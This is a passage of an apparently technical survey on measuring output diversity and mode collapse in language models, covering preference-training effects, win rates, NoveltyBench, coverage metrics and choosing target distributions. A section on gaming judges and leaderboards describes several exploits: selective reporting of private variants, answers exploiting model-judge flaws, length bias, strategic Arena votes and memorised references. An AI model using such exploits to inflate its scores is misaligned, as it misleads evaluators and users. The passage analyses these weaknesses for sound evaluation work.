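Judges also tend to share a preference for familiar text, which works directly against variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling*. They used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured typicality as a response's average log probability per token under a base model. More typical responses got higher ratings for overall helpfulness, and the estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Because the pairs' ratings were matched only on correctness, part of the effect may reflect real merits, such as clarity, that also make text more predictable.

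*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what this bias does in training. Let the reward for an answer be its true quality plus α times its log probability under the base model, p₀. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the base model. The optimum is:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality of y / β)

When all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels. The exponent remains, so even a slight preference for familiar answers sharpens the distribution, as a lower temperature would. If the base model names colours as people do and α equals β, the trained model answers blue 78% of the time, red 20% and green 2%. If α is three times β, blue reaches 94%.

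Some variety seems to remain after the sharpening. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high.

### What training on preferences does to variety

Even without typicality bias, training on preferences pushes towards collapse, because the average reward is linear in p for the same reason the win rate is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and adds that a KL penalty counteracts the pressure but doesn't remove it. Suppose training starts from the honest colour model and rewards each answer by its chance of beating the honest model's output. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal trained model answers blue 64% of the time, red 28% and green 8%. With β = 0.1, it answers blue 89% of the time, red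 10% and green 1%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion about common settings, including weak penalties.

In an early experiment for *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, made the personas even less varied. Their own method builds each pair from a pool of outputs, using the most unusual of the good ones as the preferred response and the most ordinary of the bad ones as the rejected response. This made the personas up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did. In a story task it raised diversity by 74.6% while win rates stayed about the same, as one would expect if win rates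 don't measure variety.

Newer models can write very similar stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, giving each model five wordings of the request 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

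Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source only in OLMo 3, the one model with public training data. About 3.8% of the stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised examples, 8.0% in the preferred responses used for DPO, and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. Even the highest share is far too low to explain the output by imitation alone, so something in training must amplify the words. Preference optimisation is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this by retraining the model without the stories that contain them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety training may also steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the other stories.

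Other evidence is mixed on which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison of several model families in which some lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, as Parikh's OLMo model did. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning from human preferences made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction following.

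Training on preferences can destroy a model's output even when its ranking accuracy, the usual measure of progress, is excellent. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to a driving situation by safety. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time, but when it generated its own text, it repeated the meaningless fragment "textt" almost every time.

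The training objective depends only on the differences between the responses' scores. Training had shifted the model's internal state in nearly the same way for good and bad responses. This shift barely changed those differences but raised one odd token above all others. Li and colleagues tried this objective on 17 base models, and 14 collapsed. Standard DPO did not cause such a collapse in their tests.

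Ranking accuracy of this kind measures how a model orders existing texts, whereas a win rate compares the texts it generates with another model's. Two separate reward models compared the trained models' outputs with the base model's and gave the collapsed ones lower scores. Across 17 runs, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate (rank correlation about −0.78). Win rates can therefore reveal that a model has collapsed onto nonsense, but not that it has collapsed onto a good answer.

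### Gaming judges and leaderboards

A model can also win by appealing to tastes that have little to do with quality, the best-known being a preference for longer answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their total length, to the Bradley–Terry formula, along with counts of headings, lists and bold text. Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The correction may go too far, because an answer is sometimes longer for a good reason, such as showing the steps of a calculation.

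The effect of length on today's model judges is less clear. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no effect in any of 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from that result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias related to length in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, although the position bias seen in older judges had almost disappeared. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. An evaluator should therefore test the particular judge for length bias. Adding more judges may not help much, because *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also found that two different kinds of model judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

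The extreme case is a model that gives the same response to every prompt. A person would reject that response at once, but a model judge receives the answers as part of its input, so text that exploits a flaw in the judge could in principle win regardless of the question. Checking for identical answers across unrelated prompts is an easy safeguard.

Providers can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several is too high on average, even if the versions are identical. If 27 identical models each had a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the top score would exceed their true rating by about 20 points on average. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4 in 2025. They also entered one of their own models twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069.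 Four other models scored between the two.

Arena replied that the margins of error of those two scores overlap. They do, but providers who choose their highest score benefit from that same noise. Arena estimated the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new votes arrive. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let providers test several versions privately, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release.

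Fresh votes remove the luck, but a provider can still choose the version whose style voters like best. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Training on data from the leaderboard may also help. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with a model as the judge. Arena objects that this result is weak evidence about a live leaderboard with human voters.

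A model's rank can also change because of other models and votes that don't involve it. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this to the Borda count and test it on more than 100,000 Arena votes. Much as the presence of horror changed the order of tragedy and comedy, adding copies of other models raised a model's rank, usually by one to seven places but by as many as 15. Strategic votes, including votes on pairs of other models, raised ranks by up to 20 places.

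### What win rates measure well

Even so, win rates can reward a model for giving better answers than people do, which no proper score can. A proper score is best when the model matches the distribution of people's answers exactly, so any improvement on those answers worsens the score. If people's jokes are mostly weak, the model with the best score also tells mostly weak jokes, in the same proportions. A judge can recognise a joke that is better than every reference, so a model can win far more than half of its comparisons against human writers.

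Linearity also does no harm when a user wants one good answer. Someone who needs a complaint rewritten politely gains nothing if the model might have written a worse letter instead. Judges need only the text, so an evaluator can compare closed models on any prompts users bring, without collecting reference answers. However, *Who Defines "Best"?* notes that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety.

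An evaluator who cares about variety can use the win rate to measure quality and also check a collision ratio on repeated outputs. A more ambitious idea is to include variety in the comparison.

### Showing judges whole sets

If the judge compares a set of m outputs from each model instead of one, the expected win rate is no longer linear in p, and a model that always gives the same answer can lose. But what the judge looks for then determines which distribution wins. Suppose each judge in the colour example prefers the set that includes the colour they have in mind, and chooses at random if both sets do or neither does. These are the win rates against the honest model:

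| Model | One output each | Two outputs each | Ten outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 57% | 46% | 32% |
| Uniform | 44% | 44% | 51% |
| Blue two-thirds, red one-third | 52% | 51% | 47% |

With two outputs per model, the honest model beats the collapsed one but loses narrowly to a model that never answers green. With ten, it loses narrowly to the uniform model. The judges are in effect computing pass@k with a hidden answer, so the result of the comparison depends on k, as pass@k does. Judges asked to pick the more varied set would favour over-dispersion more openly.

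It is better to show the judge a sample of people's answers and ask which model's set of outputs resembles it more. Even then, counting wins can favor the model with the lower average score. Suppose the judge draws one person's answer, scores each model's pair of outputs by the two-output Brier score, and declares the higher score the winner. The model that answers blue two-thirds of the time and red one-third beats the honest model in 50.2% of comparisons, although its average score is lower (0.44 against 0.46). This can happen because a wide win counts no more than a narrow one, so many narrow wins can outweigh a few heavy losses. The judge should therefore score each set, and the evaluator should average the scores.

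It remains uncertain whether judges can reliably compare two models' sets of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues showed that a language model can pick the most and least diverse responses from a pool, but they used its choices to build training pairs, not to compare sets from two models. Long sets are also hard to read attentively, and an operator who coordinates the outputs can make a set look more varied than one produced by independent requests.

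Judges also need to know how much variety is right. A judge who reads ten stories from one model will notice a problem if five of them feature a lighthouse, but has no obvious way to tell whether two tragedies in ten are too few unless the evaluator has also collected stories that people wrote for the same prompt.

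## Counting distinct answers and covering human ones

An evaluator can easily measure variety by drawing several outputs for a prompt and counting how many differ, without a judge or any human answers. Such counts expose mode collapse, which pass@1 and win rates miss. But they have no target level of variety, so they keep rising as a model becomes over-dispersed and can rise even further when it becomes incoherent.

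### Four ways to count

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of sequences. It measures wording, which can be a poor guide to content. "My answer is blue" and "I would pick blue" contain seven different words out of eight, so their distinct-1 is 0.88. "My answer is blue" and "My answer is red" score only 0.63, although they give different answers. Long outputs also tend to score lower because common words recur.

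*Average embedding similarity* is the part of the kernel score that doesn't involve the references. Lower values mean more variety. With exact matching, it is the collision probability.

The *effective number of answers* is e^H, where H is again the Shannon entropy of p, so three equally likely answers count as 3. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, prefer it to entropy because a score twice as high means the model is effectively twice as diverse.

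An evaluator can also group outputs that have the same meaning and count the groups. The expected number of different answers among k independent outputs is Σ [1 − (1 − p(a))^k], summed over all answers a, where p(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a. The table extends the colour example with a fourth model that ignores the prompt and produces a new random string every time.

| Model | Average similarity (exact match) | Effective number | Different answers in ten outputs |
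|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.46 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Collapsed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Random strings | almost 0 | enormous | 10.00 |

All three measures score the uniform model above the honest one, although the uniform model outputs green more than three times as often as people do. Making an answer more probable raises the count of distinct answers most when that answer is rare, because a common answer is likely to appear anyway. Scores are therefore highest when a model has as many different answers as possible, all equally likely, which is why the random strings score highest. Each measure needs a separate test of whether the answers are valid.

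The effective number has a further problem with small samples. Ten outputs can never show more than ten effective answers, so equal samples understate the variety of the more varied model. Wright and colleagues correct for this with an estimate from ecology of *coverage*, the share of the model's probability that belongs to answers already seen:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

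Here n is the sample size, f₁ the number of answers seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. For six blues, three reds and one green, the estimate is 0.9. If all ten answers differ, it is 0, since the next answer will probably be new too. Before comparing models, Wright and colleagues shrink the better-covered samples until all samples have the same estimated coverage.

### NoveltyBench

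*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) combines a count of distinct answers with a rating of their quality. It has 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 100 that the researchers wrote or chose themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle". Each model answers each prompt ten times, independently and at temperature 1.

Two outputs count as the same answer if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are one answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. The model agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100, though the paper's appendix gives the figure as 71%. To group outputs, the model compares each new one with a random member of every existing group. The output joins the first group that matches, or starts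 a new group if none match.

Classification errors can make a model's answers look more varied than they are. If the classifier wrongly separates one in five equivalent pairs, and its errors are independent, a model that gives ten paraphrases of a single answer would appear to give about two distinct answers. Small differences between the least varied models therefore mean little.

The benchmark's main score, *utility*, imagines a user who looks at the outputs one by one and asks for another with probability r each time:

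utility = (1 − r)/(1 − r^k) · Σ r^(i−1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

The term newᵢ is 1 if output i belongs to a new group and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the quality score, from 1 to 10, that a reward model gives the output. With r = 0.8 and ten outputs, an answer of quality 10 repeated ten times scores 2.24, while ten different answers of quality 3 score 3. Whether a user would prefer the ten weaker answers surely depends on the task.

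The quality rating prevents random strings from scoring well. If each gets the lowest rating, their utility is 1. But the rating does not account for the proportions. If every real colour has quality 10, the uniform model scores 4.79, the honest one 4.27 and the collapsed one 2.24.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including these:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
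|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gives by far the most distinct answers but has lower utility than GPT-4o, so many of those answers must be poor. The small Gemma model scores higher than the larger one on both measures.

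Eight of the researchers answered the 100 curated prompts themselves, and their answers varied more than those of most models. When asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five of GPT-4o's published answers were the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Three large models roughly matched the people's variety when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. But these answers depend on each other, so this result is not evidence about p.

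Developers have since begun to train models on scores of this kind. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO ignores diversity when there are only two outputs per prompt. This is presumably because both outputs get the same bonus for differing from each other, and subtracting the group's average cancels it. With eight outputs, GRPO reached 3.51 distinct answers and a utility of 4.12, while a variant called Team-GRPO reached 4.55 and 4.68. The reward model used in training came from the same family as the benchmark's own scorer, and a model trained on one scorer may learn its quirks, so the researchers also used a newer version of the benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups and scores the outputs.

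### Why sampling settings trade validity for diversity

Raising the temperature to increase a low count often gives disappointing results, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why. They score validity (the total probability of valid answers) separately from diversity (the effective number of valid answers divided by the number that exist), and trace the conflict between them to two faults in the model's token probabilities.

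One fault is in the distribution's shape. A few tokens take almost all the probability, and behind them comes a very long tail of tokens that are individually improbable but numerous. Suppose a model gives blue 90%, red 8% and green 1%, and spreads the last 1% evenly over 1,000 words that aren't colours. Raising the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
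| 1.0 | 99% | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 0.61 |
| 2.0 | 30% | 0.72 |

Raising the temperature makes all the improbable words more likely, including green, and together the 1,000 wrong words gain far more probability than green does.

Cutting off the tail would solve the problem here, because the three colours are the three most probable tokens. Real models often also mix valid and invalid tokens in the ranking. If "the" ranks above "green", any cutoff that keeps "green" must also keep "the". Banayeeanzade and colleagues continued individual tokens into complete outputs and had a language model judge whether those outputs were valid. In a story task with Qwen3.5-35B, valid tokens still appeared far down the ranking, among many invalid ones.

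To separate the two faults, they tested a cutoff based on how many tokens are valid at each step, but not which ones. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this cutoff reached full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked the states correctly, and ordinary cutoffs failed only because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. On random numbers, the same cutoff did not reach full diversity, so the ranking was also at fault.

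A cutoff's small losses at each step multiply over a long answer, as they do when truncation removes words that people chose. The paper also proves a limit for temperature alone, assuming that valid tokens rank above invalid ones and that probabilities fall geometrically with rank. As validity approaches 1, diversity can be at most about 2^(−m), where m is the number of steps with a real choice, so ten such steps leave at most about a thousandth of the possible diversity.

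Better information about validity increases diversity. When the researchers filtered out invalid tokens at only the first two steps, the embedding diversity of the outputs rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. This supports their view that the missing answers are in the model's distribution, but that its probabilities make them hard to sample without also producing invalid ones.

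### Artificial Hivemind

Nobody can list all the valid answers to most open-ended prompts, so researchers use embedding similarity instead. The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 70 models and reports on 25 in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended queries from real users 50 times. The average similarity of a model's answers to one query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a social media page.

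A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same query share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison using responses from 43 of the original models. They paired responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety. A shared prompt therefore explains a good part of the similarity, but not all of it.

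Newer models also give repetitive answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Of the 750 metaphors about time that these models wrote, 80.5% used a river.

An effective number can depend heavily on the format of the responses. For the same metaphors, it was 6.23 across the whole collection but only 1.86 across the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor. Most of the other responses listed several, which five of the models did regularly. An operator could therefore raise this score by having a model list alternatives.

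Embedding measures can also rise much more than the number of distinct ideas. Telling the models that they were poets known for startling imagery produced a 66% rise in a measure of how many directions each model's embeddings spread in. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of responses that a language model could not assign to any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may be original, but the embedding measure does not distinguish original responses from obscure ones.

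The most serious gap is the lack of human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so most of the time might have collapsed onto one answer, or it might reflect fairly accurately what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors from crowdworkers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Covering the human answers

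*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) starts from human answers instead. It splits them at random into equal reference and held-out samples, and draws the same number of outputs from the model. It then embeds all the texts and surrounds each reference answer with a neighbourhood of fixed radius. The radius is the median distance from a reference answer to its 15th nearest neighbour in that sample.

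*Coverage* here means the share of reference answers that have at least one model output in their neighbourhood. Ecologists use the same word for a different measure, which doesn't require human answers. The *in-boundary rate* is the share of outputs that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one reference answer, so it serves as a validity test. The held-out human sample is the benchmark for both.

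Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: new uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. The table gives the models' average coverage over 50 random splits.

| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
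| Fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

The models fell furthest behind people on unusual answers, at the edges of the human distribution. Each model added to a pool helped less than the one before, and the pool never reached the human level. At temperature 1.0, between 92% and 97% of outputs were inside the boundary, compared with 90% to 93% of the held-out people's answers. An in-boundary rate above the human one probably means that the model's answers are too typical.

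The meaning of "covered" varies with the task. Two people and two language models inspected matched pairs and judged 77% of the covered rope uses clearly similar to the nearest output. For fan fiction, only 32% of covered passages had clearly similar events. The fan-fiction comparison is also uneven, because the human texts were excerpts written for a fan site, whereas the models wrote complete short stories on request.

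The main weakness of coverage is that one output near a human answer counts as much as a thousand. In the colour example, if only exact matches count as near, expected coverage equals pass@k with a hidden answer, where k is the number of outputs. With ten outputs, the uniform model again scores higher than the honest one, so an over-dispersed model can beat the human benchmark. With 2,000 outputs, as in the fan-fiction test, a model that answers blue 99% of the time and red and green 0.5% each covers practically everything and has a perfect in-boundary rate.

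Low coverage is thus much stronger evidence than high coverage. The tested models had low coverage even though a single nearby output would have been enough to cover each answer. If a later model has high coverage, the evaluator will still need a kernel score on the same embeddings to check the proportions.

### Are models becoming more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one response to each of the Artificial Hivemind queries and to each of ten requests for unusual uses of an object. The researchers compared models from different providers released at about the same time. The average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the queries.

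Parikh found a similar drift in one-word answers. Newer models, up to GPT-6.1 Sol, tended to give more common answers. Across six providers, the correlation between release order and how unusual a model's answers are was −0.27. It weakened to −0.12, well within the range expected by chance, when small models and flagships were grouped separately, so part of the apparent trend may come from changes in the sizes of the models that providers release.

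Factual claims show the opposite trend. Wright and colleagues gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims that imply each other. The effective number of claims generally rose from one model generation to the next, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621 per topic. Up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic averaged 3,110, at least 18.7% more than any model. Giving models search results increased the diversity of their claims, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

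These counts include claims whether or not they are true, so a model could raise its score by inventing facts. They also pool responses to 200 prompts, so a model that always gave the same response to a given wording could still look varied, as it could with MAUVE.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, replaced the single similarity score with 25 measures of content and form. They drew at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they calculated the average distance between responses from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs across all prompts and models, and then combined the three:

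N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

N is 1 if responses from different models are as similar as two responses from the same model, and 0 if they are only as similar as random pairs.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
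| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The models look almost interchangeable when compared by embedding, but they are much easier to tell apart by their wording, and easier still by their opening phrases. In a test with 90 pairs of responses, the similarity of whole-response embeddings had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. The whole-response embeddings had a correlation of 0.14 with ratings of similarity in form, which was not statistically significant.

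The choice of measure even changes the direction of the trend. Among 15 open models from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' results, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Each model's own responses to a prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. That need not contradict the rise in factual claims, because a model can repeat itself more on each prompt and still make more different claims across 200 prompts. Calibrated diversity depends on the repetition on a single prompt, but Qiu and colleagues had no human responses to show how much repetition would be normal.

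## Choosing the target distribution and running the test

A proper score is best when a model matches the target, so which model scores best depends largely on the choice of target. The evaluator has to choose the target before collecting any data, because the target determines whose answers to collect and how to weight them.

### Four targets for one prompt

When a model's outputs stand in for people's answers, as in a simulated survey, the natural target is how often people give each answer, but the evaluator still has to decide which people to count. Skobelev and colleagues used unweighted survey answers, so each respondent counted equally. National surveys usually publish weights that correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents, and an evaluator who wants the opinion of a whole country should apply them to the references. Details in the prompt also narrow the population. If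 the prompt gives a person's age, the target is how often people of that age give each answer.

Giving every valid answer equal weight suits a request for a random city, but this target depends on how the evaluator divides up the answers. For example, if the valid answers to a request for a color are blue, red and green, each gets a third. If the evaluator splits blue into navy and sky blue, the two shades of blue together get half, although the task is the same.

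Sometimes several answers are worth having but some are better than others, as with advertising slogans. The evaluator can then weight people's answers by quality:

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here q₀(y) is the share of people who give answer y, r(y) is its rating, and β sets how much ratings matter, with a smaller β giving them more weight. The optimum of preference training with a KL penalty has the same form, with the starting model's distribution in place of q₀. Suppose raters score green 2.2 points above blue and red because they like unusual colours. With β = 2, the target is 50% blue, 25% red and 25% green. Green's share rises to 50% with β = 1 and 90% with β = 0.5. Data can't determine β, so the evaluator has to choose a value and justify it. The raters' preference for typical text also becomes part of the target.

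Finally, a particular user may need something quite specific. A game-show contestant who has to guess the most popular colour needs "blue" every time.

The table gives the Brier scores of the three usual models and of the model that answers green 60% of the time, blue 30% and red 10%. The quality-weighted target uses β = 1.

| Target | Honest | Collapsed | Uniform | Mostly green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
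| People's shares | **0.46** | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Equal weights | 0.21 | −0.33 | **0.33** | 0.21 |
| Weighted by quality | 0.14 | −0.33 | 0.33 | **0.37** |
| Always blue | 0.74 | **1.00** | 0.33 | 0.14 |

A different model wins under each target, so an evaluator who chooses the target after seeing the outputs can choose the winner. When two targets are plausible, it is better to announce both beforehand and report both rankings.

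### The objection from the best answer

Most users want the best answer a model can give, and a typical human answer may be wrong. Suppose 60% of people answer a medical question correctly and 40% repeat a myth. If the target is this human distribution, a model that repeats the myth 40% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.52, where higher is better, while a model that is always right gets 0.20.

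A health agency needs this ranking to estimate how many people believe the myth. But it is the wrong ranking for a patient asking for advice, so people's raw shares are the wrong target for that use. Several methods avoid this result while keeping the score proper, but none works everywhere.

The evaluator can filter the references, as Skobelev and colleagues did when they compared programs only with human solutions that a programming contest had accepted. Filtering needs a dependable checker, and it changes the proportions of the remaining answers. Suppose half of programmers try a short, tricky method and half a longer, safer one, and 20% of the tricky programs pass compared with 80% of the safe ones. The safe method then makes up 80% of the references, so a model that uses both methods equally often and without mistakes looks over-dispersed. Filtering and reweighting also give no credit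 to an answer that no person gave, however good it is, because neither can raise its share above zero.

The evaluator can also report correctness separately, next to a score for the proportions among correct outputs. Both numbers are necessary, because a model that is right 10% of the time can have perfect proportions within that 10%. But there is no obvious way to rank two models when each is better on one of the numbers. If the references contain only valid answers, the evaluator can instead add a fixed bonus for every valid output to the Brier score. Matching the target maximises both parts, so the total is still strictly proper. This is no longer true if the bonus differs between valid answers. In the colour example, an extra 0.2 for each blue output changes the highest-scoring distribution to 67% blue, 27% red and 7% green.

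A third possibility is voting, which means sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. An honest distribution contains more information than a single favourite answer, since a user can find the favourite by voting but can't recover the 60–40 split from a model that always gives the same answer. In the medical example, the majority among 25 independent outputs is right 85% of the time, and among 101 outputs 98% of the time. But if 60% of people believe the myth, the majority among 25 outputs is right only 15% of the time, which is worse than a single output. Voting also can't pick the best joke, because the most common joke is rarely the funniest, and it requires many outputs for each question.

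The objection therefore holds for questions with one checkable answer, where accuracy is the better measure. It is much weaker where people legitimately differ. For cases in between, such as fiction, a proper score on human references can detect collapse but shouldn't be the only measure of quality.

### Collecting and dividing references

People should see the same wording as the model, and each should answer alone. Crowdworkers may pass the task to a language model, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues discarded the metaphors they had collected. Text written before chatbots existed avoids that problem, but the models under test were probably trained on it. Supervised sessions avoid both problems but cost more.

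The evaluator needs three separate groups of answers: one for choosing the embedding and the rules for pooling equivalent answers, one to serve as references, and one to score as if it were a model. All the answers from one person belong in the same group. When Yang and colleagues tested how much of the human range models cover, they dropped embedding directions in which texts hardly vary. They fitted this step and the neighbourhood radius to the reference sample alone, and refitted both for each random split, so neither the held-out people nor the models could influence the measure. Repeating the split averages out chance differences between splits, but it can't make up for recruiting too few people or the wrong ones.

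### Many prompts or many references

One reference per prompt is enough to rank models. Waghmare and Ziegel justify this with a theorem that a strictly proper score, averaged over varying cases, is best only if the forecast matches the right distribution in practically every case, so a model can't make up for collapse on one prompt with extra variety on another.

For a fixed number of references, spreading them over more prompts also gives a more precise average. Suppose the true gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a variance of 0.1, and each reference, scored with fresh outputs, adds noise with a variance of 0.9. With 1,000 references, the standard error of the average gap is:

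| Prompts | References per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.077 |

The squared distance from the target and the collision ratio each need at least two references for the same prompt. Observing rare answers takes far more, since an evaluator must ask 299 people to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that 1% of people give. A sensible compromise is to collect two references for most prompts and a few hundred for a handful, which the evaluator can study closely.

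### Drawing the outputs

Each output should come from a separate request, and every model should supply the same number of outputs, because plug-in scores, coverage and counts of distinct answers all depend on that number.

Refusals and blank replies count as answers. If the evaluator drops them, the remaining outputs no longer follow p. A reply can be blank simply because the limit on output length was too low. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that the model's reasoning counts towards this limit, so a request can end before any answer appears. If some answers tend to follow longer reasoning, a low limit removes them more often than others.

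The evaluator should also make sure all the outputs come from the same model. Anthropic offers an optional setting that reruns a declined request on a different Claude model, and the evaluator should leave it off. Google (2026) announced in October that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so anyone who repeats an earlier test under the old name will be measuring a different model. Saving every output with its date lets the evaluator rescore the original model later.

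### Confidence intervals

Each prompt counts as one independent result. Fifty outputs for one prompt show how a model does on that prompt but not on others, so counting them as fifty independent results makes the confidence interval far too narrow. To compare two models, the evaluator scores both against the same references, takes the difference in score on each prompt and averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

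Suppose the average difference is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 1, about the same as for the honest and collapsed colour models under the two-output score. With 400 prompts, the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18, so we can't yet tell which model is better. If the same average held over 1,600 prompts, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.13. Waghmare and Ziegel list formal tests for such differences, including one by Diebold and Mariano that allows neighbouring cases to be related.

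A leaderboard needs more caution than a single comparison. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still differ at the 5% level by chance.

### Keeping the references hidden

A model that has memorised the references can outscore an honest one. In the colour example, it can output the reference colour both times and get a two-output Brier score of 1, while the honest model averages 0.46.

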